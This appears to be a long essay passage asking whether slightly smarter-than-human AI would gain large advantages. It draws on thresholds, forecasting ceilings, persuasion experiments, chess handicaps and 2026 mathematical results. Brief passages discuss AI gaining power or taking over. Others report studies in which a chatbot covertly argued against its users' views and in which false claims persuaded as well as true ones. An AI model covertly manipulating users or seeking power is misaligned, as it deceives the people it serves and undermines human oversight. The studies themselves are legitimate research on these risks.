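| Chance of passing on a skill | Multiplier per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.967 | Skills halve every 20 generations |
| 95% | 1.017 | Skills double every 42 generations |
| 100% | 1.067 | Skills double every 11 generations |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Below about 93%, the group forgets faster than it invents. Just above that, its knowledge grows without limit, although an observer who met one member of each group would hardly notice a difference. A second improvement of five points makes growth about four times as fast, which would be extremely valuable, but it can't repeat the change from decline to growth.

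So premise 3 is true in a restricted sense. A modest improvement can have enormous effects if it takes a mind past the point where something begins to build on itself.

AI may also be able to share knowledge much better than humans can. One reply to Skalse is that human language is primitive compared with copying a trained AI. Skalse agrees that copying would give AI great advantages, and expects that AI systems left unchecked would end up with most of the power on Earth. But because these advantages would come from copying, an AI no cleverer than a person could have them too.

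### What evolution selected for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Ngo quotes at length, raises a different objection. He argues that evolution favoured whatever helped each animal survive and reproduce, not skill at engineering or science, and a chimpanzee gains little from understanding technology slightly better. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and those abilities began to help with survival and reproduction, progress was sudden.

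Chimpanzees may be useless in an office, but no one has ever bred them for office work. AI developers, in contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the simple improvements early and make more gradual progress.

The comparison with dogs supports Christiano's point. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. People have lived with dogs for many thousands of years and have kept the ones that understood them. Selection for this ability apparently gave dogs a skill that chimpanzees don't have, without making dogs cleverer in general.

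Ngo finds the objection plausible but doubts that developers are so much better than evolution at noticing what matters. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after the book *Perceptrons* criticized them in 1969, yet all the leading models now use them. Developers may also train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. An important ability could then appear suddenly without anyone having aimed for it.

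He also considers why animals have so little culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is Christiano's, that evolution did not directly select for it, 40% that culture is of little use to animals without better thinking and social skills, and 15% that it is too complex for them. These are rough guesses, and the question is unsettled. If culture became useful only after other skills had improved, a similar jump could happen in AI even though developers are looking for it.

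Language models have so far fitted Christiano's expectation fairly well. They were useful for writing and programming well before they could match experts, so there was no long period in which they were as little use for office work as a chimpanzee would be. A later jump is still possible, but the ape comparison has been a poor guide to how AI has developed.

### How wide is the human range?

If the village idiot and Einstein are close together on the longer scale of intelligence, an AI should pass from one level to the other very quickly. An AI slightly more intelligent than Einstein might be only negligibly different from him on that scale, or it might be as far ahead of him as he is ahead of the village idiot.

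AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looked at how long this had taken in particular skills:

- **Chess:** about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1300, a weak club player, to 2800, a world champion.
- **Go:** about 25 years to cover most of the human range.
- **Draughts:** about 40 years from a program that could challenge a decent amateur, in 1952, to one that beat the second-highest-rated player ever, in 1994.
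- **The quiz show Jeopardy!:** two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best players in 2011, and probably at least a decade to cross the whole human range.

These cases are evidence against the idea that AI always passes quickly through the human range, but they aren't a fair sample. Nobody organises a contest between people and machines unless both have a chance, so skills that machines mastered at once tend to be left out. For example, electronic computers were better than any person at long calculations almost from the start, in the 1940s. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that it did not look properly at arithmetic.

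Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, also denies that similar brains imply quick progress. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all look alike. Some travel at hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely move because a part is broken. Someone who has just built a first car that crawls shouldn't expect it to go like a rocket soon. Repairing a broken rocket car might take an afternoon, but designing one from scratch could take two centuries.

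People may differ in intelligence partly because everyone carries harmful mutations, some more than others. If so, two brains can share a design even though one works much better. The difference between them is weak evidence about how hard it is to build either one or to improve on the better one.

### Four attempts to explain the slow crossings

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander was convinced by Yudkowsky's picture, but then saw that AI Impacts' evidence pointed the other way. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) considers four ways to reconcile the two.

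He started with Grace's explanation that mutations make people differ. He thought this left the main puzzle unsolved, since the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein.

Another possibility is that people use their brains very inefficiently for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful computer is locked so that it only runs the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it does a couple of operations a second. A bad chess player may be using a powerful brain just as inefficiently, and so play almost as badly as anyone can. This explanation seems right for chess but works less well for driving, which relies on vision and movement, skills that brains evolved for. When Alexander was writing, self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between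 the worst human drivers and the best.

His third explanation is that machines are uneven even within a single task, so their overall performance averages great strengths and great weaknesses. He was surprised that this average so often falls within the human range. Much of this is explained by which contests people choose, because they rarely compare themselves with machines when the result is obvious.

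Finally, Hofstadter might have been right, and the human range might be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee and continued at the same rate, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein. He compares humans to whales, which can differ in size by more than an elephant and a bacterium do. But he worries that if evolution could stretch intelligence this far in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

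Like other single scales for intelligence, Alexander's is arbitrary, and different numbers could put Einstein anywhere on it.

### Forty years or three days

More recent systems have crossed the human range much faster. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, ranked at only the 11th percentile of competitors on Codeforces, a programming contest website. In September 2025, 16 months later, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11. In mathematics, GPT-4o could solve about an eighth of the problems on an exam for strong American school students, and 30 months after its release, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.

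Yudkowsky has said that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He thinks AI arguably reached the lower level only in 2024. It has advanced more slowly since then than the days or weeks some of his readers expected, but much faster than it did in chess. It has not reached the upper level, since the models Epoch AI tested in the autumn of 2026 could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

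These results seem to conflict only because people measure the human range in at least three ways: how much brains differ, how much performance differs, and how many years AI takes to cross the range. The range can be narrow by one measure and wide by another.

Chess shows how this works. Ratings follow the Elo system, in which the expected score of the stronger player is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference in rating. A player rated 2800 should score more than 99.9% against one rated 1300. The two players' brains have the same parts, but the performance gap is enormous.

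The number of years depends on how fast computing power grows. Yudkowsky notes that each doubling of a chess program's computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points. If each doubling adds 60 points, a gain of 1,500 points takes 25 doublings. With one doubling every 18 months, that is about 38 years, close to what happened. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today, the same 25 doublings would take seven and a half years. This is a simplification, because better chess algorithms also helped.

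The contrast is even more extreme in Go, where researchers spent decades looking for a program design that could beat the best human players. With such a design, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero crossed the entire range of human skill in three days in 2017. It began with random moves and, by playing against itself, became better than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

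Yudkowsky may be right that the village idiot and Einstein have minds of similar design, and AI Impacts is right that AI can take decades to get from one's level to the other's. Neither fact settles how much a slightly better mind could do. That depends on the difference in performance, which can be large or small even when the difference in design is small.

### One threshold or several

The comparison with apes gives little reason to expect that small increases in intelligence generally have large effects. The difference in intelligence between the species was probably large, and much of its effect came through culture, which took hundreds of thousands of years to produce even farming. People also differ from one another by several standard deviations in intelligence, and no genius has gained an advantage over other people like the one humans have over chimpanzees.

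The comparison shows that at least one threshold existed, and that the minds just beyond it changed the world. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but he is extremely sceptical that none remain. People can't rewrite their own brains or carry out a billion steps of reasoning without a mistake, and gaining either ability might mean crossing another threshold.

Even if there are more thresholds above the human level, an AI slightly above that level will cross one only if the threshold happens to be just above it too. Humans are near the threshold for culture because our ancestors began to build civilisations when they were only just able to. There is no obvious reason for the next threshold to be near the human level.

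AI research may be an exception, because human researchers currently do much of the work of improving AI. An AI slightly better than the best of them could take over that work, and each improved version might then find the next improvement sooner. This would resemble the growth of culture above 93%, but only if the gains outpaced the growing difficulty of the problems. Otherwise, each improvement would be smaller than the one before. An AI only slightly better than a median adult would be far below the level of the best researchers.

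## Tasks on which more intelligence stops helping

A small gain in intelligence can let a mind achieve far more if it crosses a threshold. On some tasks, though, even a large gain doesn't help, because the mind already does as well as any mind could.

### An unbeatable player, a fair coin and the weather

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. An adult can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and after that even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, could only draw against them. Chess may have a similar limit at a much higher level of skill. The best chess programs draw so many games against each other from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

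With a fair coin, the obstacle is a lack of information. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always gives heads a 50% chance scores 0.25, and no one can do better on average. More generally, if an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the average score is

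p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which remains however well a forecaster uses the available information. Better thinking can remove only the second term. If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the irreducible error is 0.21. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and says 50% scores 0.25, so perfect judgement lowers the score by only 0.04.

New information can raise this ceiling on accuracy or remove it. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it always lands the same way up. Anyone who knows the machine's settings can predict the result with certainty.

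The weather is harder, because it is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4°C. Then

useful days = log₂(6.4 / error in today's measurement)

| Error in today's measurement | Useful days of forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 6 |
| 0.05°C | 7 |
| 0.01°C | 9.3 |
| 0.0001°C | 16 |
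| 0.0000000001°C | 36 |

Halving the measurement error extends a weather forecast by one day. If halving it requires averaging readings from four times as many thermometers, extending the forecast by ten days requires about a million times as many. An AI that somehow worked out today's temperature 1,000 times as precisely from the same instruments would also gain only ten days. Those days could save many lives before a hurricane, but they are a small gain from such a large advantage.

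### Making the ball rounder

Some researchers think people are already close to the ceiling on much of what matters. In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is a ratio, roughly how much skill a mind gets out of the information it has, and that this ratio has a maximum. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in the newsletter Noahpinion as comparing greater intelligence to "making the ball rounder" instead of making a tower taller. Further polishing hardly changes a ball that is already almost perfectly round.

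Chollet accepts that even clever people fall short of maximum intelligence. He also expects machines to have faster processing and unlimited, perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from external tools. Those tools have drawbacks of their own, as do SF's memory system and algebra.

Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when discussing where to have lunch. There may not be a much better way to choose a restaurant than the one thoughtful people already use.

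Chollet's comparison of intelligence to the roundness of a ball is weak because a small improvement in the ratio can matter a lot. Reducing mistakes from 1% of steps to 0.1% is like making the ball only slightly rounder, but it makes long chains of reasoning much more reliable.

Smith also objects that some parts of nature and society may follow real patterns that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain to anyone else. Language seems to be an example, since linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer talk, and language models learned to talk without them. No one knows how many more such patterns there are, but if there are many, a group of people with good tools would still miss them, because its members can share only what they can put into words.

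The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are few real tasks on which people are as limited as they are at chess. On many others, they expect irreducible error to be high and human performance to be close to the best possible. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

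### How far ahead people can see

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala examines the claim that unpredictability limits the value of intelligence. He agrees that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think that people are close to them.

His best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. Participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. The most accurate, known as superforecasters, beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead.

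This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that politics is as chaotic as the weather in the table. If errors doubled every day, forecasting 200 days further ahead would require measurements 2^200 times as precise, but superforecasters mostly read the same news as everyone else. Much of the other participants' error must therefore have been avoidable. But the result doesn't show that the superforecasters could have done much better.

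Sotala also explains why experts in some fields predict badly even when better prediction may be possible. People develop expertise only if they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback and predict well. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. Poor predictions in such a field could come from irreducible error or from a lack of practice with feedback, and an AI could practise on thousands of past cases.

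Some questions seem impossible to answer. Tetlock found in an earlier study that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. They asked readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways no one could have predicted.

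Between these extremes, limited working memory may be an obstacle. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes. One economist, for example, predicted fairly accurately how Poland would change after communism using inflation, unemployment and exchange rates. But he expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he overestimated how ruthlessly the government would close unproductive factories. Sotala suggests that an AI could include many more causes and correct its model after each mistake.

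He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence stopped helping at exactly the level human biology allows, since biological limits such as the width of the birth canal have nothing to do with how predictable the world is. This is a good argument against a single ceiling for all tasks. It is a weaker argument against a ceiling on any one task, because a ceiling below the human level requires no coincidence, as in noughts and crosses.

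Many tasks can be done without predicting far ahead. A thermostat keeps a house warm without predicting the weather, and a chess master wins without planning the whole game from the first move. Sotala doubts that an AI could make one perfect plan for gaining power, but thinks it could still react to events better than its opponents.

### Persuasion by volume

If people were close to the ceiling in persuasion, the best human persuaders would be about as good as any AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in almost 19,000 online conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an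 AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

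The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

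The AI's advantage came mostly from speed, with no sign that its arguments were better. This fits Chollet's view that people are already near the maximum in quality and that machines will surpass them in other ways. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, and short messages leave little room for that. A different approach might have worked better at human speed.

In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for it for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence on average, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

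Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These people had agreed to a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. First, 3,160 Americans spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

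Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 SD. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 SD. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted about 1% and 21% of the votes, respectively.

One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of those people never saw a mention. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged only about 0.057 SD among them. That is less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark evidently does much less than a sustained argument.

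Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. The chatbot in the basic-income study needed people's attention, and a lack of persuasive skill was not its main obstacle. A more intelligent chatbot would also have had to wait for an opening or risk annoying its users.

The idea that nobody could be much more persuasive than a human expert is therefore wrong, at least for short written conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is harder to judge, because nobody in these experiments had to act against an important interest of their own. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and the donation result, which counts against their prediction, involved giving away only part of a £1 bonus.

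### A tie with the superforecasters

AI has improved quickly at forecasting, too. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events, so the answers can't have been in their training data. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and the economy.

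The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, 0.101. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been perfect, that gap would mean GPT-4.5's were typically off by about 14 percentage points. The institute's later update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports that by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

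Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared improving machines with human scores from a single exercise in 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI systems with ten professional forecasters. On a scale where zero is a tie and negative scores favor the professionals, the AI team scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The last difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though people took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12, much worse than the best ten, so adding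 more systems didn't make up for the added ones being weaker.

As of December 2026, the forecasting prediction still holds, but only barely. AI has matched trained people without clearly beating them. We would expect this if both had reached a ceiling, but also if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The next few seasons should help show which is true.

The scores alone don't show how much better than the superforecasters a forecaster could do. If every question had a true probability of 9% or 91%, even a perfect forecaster would have an average score of about 0.082, roughly what the superforecasters scored. If the available information were enough to be almost certain of each answer, a perfect forecaster would score close to zero. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

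Betting markets might show whether forecasting can still improve, because a better forecaster could make money from them. The evidence so far is mixed. ForecastBench gives its participants the current market price, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of them reliably beat it. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a company founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi.

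Even a forecaster near the limit of what can be predicted can benefit from a small advantage by using it often. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets does barely better than chance on any one bet, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 of them. A government deciding whether to go to war can't rely on such averages, because it makes that decision only once.

### Chess without a knight

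Skill can only partly make up for a lack of resources. Chess players can measure this by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight three and a queen nine, and each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

In 2016, the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo still won one game and drew three. In 2020, it played the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights, about 8% of its material, and lost 5–1 despite being a much stronger player.

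But the missing knight didn't set a fixed limit. Komodo chose moves as if its opponent would reply almost perfectly, which is a poor approach for a losing player. Developers of another program, Leela, later trained a version specifically to play without a knight. It keeps the position complicated to give people chances to make mistakes, and it has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

Skill helped in these games because people make mistakes. Leela would presumably lose to a perfect opponent if it started without a knight, however well it played. People make fewer mistakes when they have an hour to think than when they have three minutes, so the time limit matters too.

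In noughts and crosses, a player who gets one extra move at the start can always win, even against a perfect opponent. The player takes the centre and a corner, which forces the opponent to block, and then makes two threats at once. In poker, a much better player with a small stack of chips can easily lose in one evening but will probably win over a year.

Real conflicts and markets have far more possible moves than chess, and people handle them badly, so a more intelligent side should have more ways to win with fewer resources. But one side may start with a thousand times as much money as the other, or with an army when the other has none. An AI's chances would depend on how large its disadvantage was and how often its opponents made mistakes, so we can't infer from its success at chess whether it could defeat a government.

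### Limits that apply to any mind

However intelligent an AI became, some limits would remain. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Sending signals faster than light, or computing without limit in a finite space |
| Real time | Rushing experiments that no one can simulate well enough, such as those on living things or whole economies |
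| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly, without energy or materials, or in every form that logic allows |
| Ignorance | Predicting or controlling things perfectly from incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Solving every instance of certain problems exactly in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

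Current technology is very far from some of these limits. The physical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 chip uses over 200 million times as much energy for each arithmetic operation. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, engineers could in principle make chips more than 200,000 times as efficient.

The limits from complexity theory are often less strict than they sound, because many concern the worst case and a good approximation may be enough. A van driver with 20 deliveries can make them in over two quintillion different orders. Finding the shortest route can be hard when there are many stops, but ordinary software usually gets within a few per cent of it. A superintelligence could therefore shorten the route by at most those few per cent by choosing a better order.

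An AI only slightly above human level would be limited by missing information and by the time that some processes take, just as people are. It would have to wait for the results of clinical trials, and it couldn't deduce a foreign leader's private intentions if no evidence revealed them. It could still choose better trials or notice evidence that others had missed.

Genewein and colleagues point out that their list doesn't show which particular feats are possible. For example, it doesn't show whether an AI could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or return the climate to its pre-industrial state.

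## What AI systems at human level have changed so far

The best AI systems of 2026 are human-level in the looser sense that they are better than a person at some things and worse at others. The year is therefore a partial test of what such systems can do. In mathematics they went far beyond what almost anyone had forecast, but most people's working lives changed very little.

### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

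In the spring of 2025, a group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. An expert might have found any one of the improvements in a few months.

Eighteen months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each large whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, adding up these chances would give an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number n. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that the error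 in this estimate never grows much faster than √n. The number of heads in n coin tosses differs from n/2 by about as much. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000, well below √n, which is a million. Computers had found the same pattern wherever they checked, but only a proof could establish it for every n.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeros of a certain function, which determine how large the error can get. He thought all the important zeros lie on one line. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove this but had raised the known minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, AI had proved that none of them is more than 3/8 away from the line, which limits the error to roughly n^(7/8). For n = 10^24,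 that allows an error of about 10^21, while the full hypothesis allows only about 10^12.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude found it. They built on an argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeated roots separately. If it has a tenfold root at every solution of some equation, that equation has at most 100 solutions. Repeated roots therefore tightly limit how many solutions an equation can have. The argument does not carry over directly to whole numbers, because mathematicians find repeated roots by differentiating, and they cannot differentiate a whole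 number.

Alpöge had found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link has the same effect as one more repetition of a root, and counting the primes up to X takes about √X links. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of suggestions as surprising as this one, and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". The chain seems to reflect better thinking as well as more effort, since a longer search would not have helped without the idea, though Alpöge helped choose the direction.

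The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, but *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean had confirmed this one by the next day, and that other people had run it through several different checking programs.

Understanding the proof will take much longer. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at two minutes each would take more than four working years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

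De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something nobody can understand is not a proof. They have a point about what mathematicians value, but the theorem is still true. Yates notes that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them now hold unconditionally.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Mowshowitz shows that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035.

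### Determinants, matrices and polyhedra

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which compares two quantities with similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a 100 × 100 table in about a million steps, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^100, or 10^30.

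The two companies proved that no method built from additions and multiplications can make the permanent cheap. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps grows at least as fast as

n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c. The exponent keeps rising as n does, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, although it could still be far below 2^n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 1/4 in place of 1/3. Researchers had seen the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

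The next day, OpenAI settled an even more practical-sounding question. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen found in the late 1960s that about n^2.81 is enough, and theorists had been lowering the exponent ever since. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues were extremely confident it was 2, so the experts had been wrong as well as slow. For n = 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion steps, and the new exponent reduces that to about a billion, ignoring constant factors. In theorists' fastest methods, those factors have usually been too large for real use. A practical version could make AI itself much cheaper, because language models spend most of their time multiplying such tables.

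Two more results from that day concern linear programming, which companies use for tasks such as finding the cheapest way to schedule aircraft or supply shops. The possible plans form a many-sided shape called a polyhedron, and the best plan is at one of its corners. A standard method walks along the edges from corner to corner. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether the shortest path between any two corners always stays within a certain limit. Francisco Santos showed in 2010 that this limit was slightly too low, but mathematicians still hoped for one that grew only as a polynomial. OpenAI's model proved that no such limit exists. It also found a way to solve any linear programme in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the number of digits in the data.

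In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reports that OpenAI released solutions to two famous problems on the same day. One was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and the other was the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns in collections of sets. Kalai had organised online collaborations on the first in 2010 and on the second in 2015 and 2016. Many able people had tried and failed to solve these problems, so the solutions are clear gains of the second kind, tasks that had been out of reach.

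Gains of the third kind, effects on the world, are much harder to find. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks the disproof has little practical relevance. According to an AI model she consulted, the smallest polyhedron the disproof constructs has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Commercial software also uses tricks that avoid the problem. Another result from that week, a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, has little practical relevance either. Three computer scientists say its main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, but the old one was slower by a factor of at most about 4 for any network that could exist.

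We also can't tell from these results which advantage produced them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time the Hirsch result took or how much people steered the model. The result might have come from exceptional reasoning, or from a million ordinary attempts and a very good checker.

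### Finding flaws and fixing them

Computer security is the clearest case of a large effect outside mathematics. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

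VulnCheck also found that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Since the number of recorded flaws has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many as before.

Developers have not fixed software flaws as fast as AI has found them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Developers had marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to them, so about 4% were fixed. Some of the others may be recent, or the ledger may be out of date. But someone has to write each fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it, so the backlog grows when AI finds flaws faster.

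### Jobs and output

In Noahpinion, Noah Smith describes recent American productivity growth as decent but not amazing, and finds no significant disruption to employment overall.

Office work shows signs of change. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall equals about 1% of the country's full-time workforce. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

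AI is one possible cause of the decline, but at least the start of it probably had other causes, such as higher interest rates. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and could not do most office jobs.

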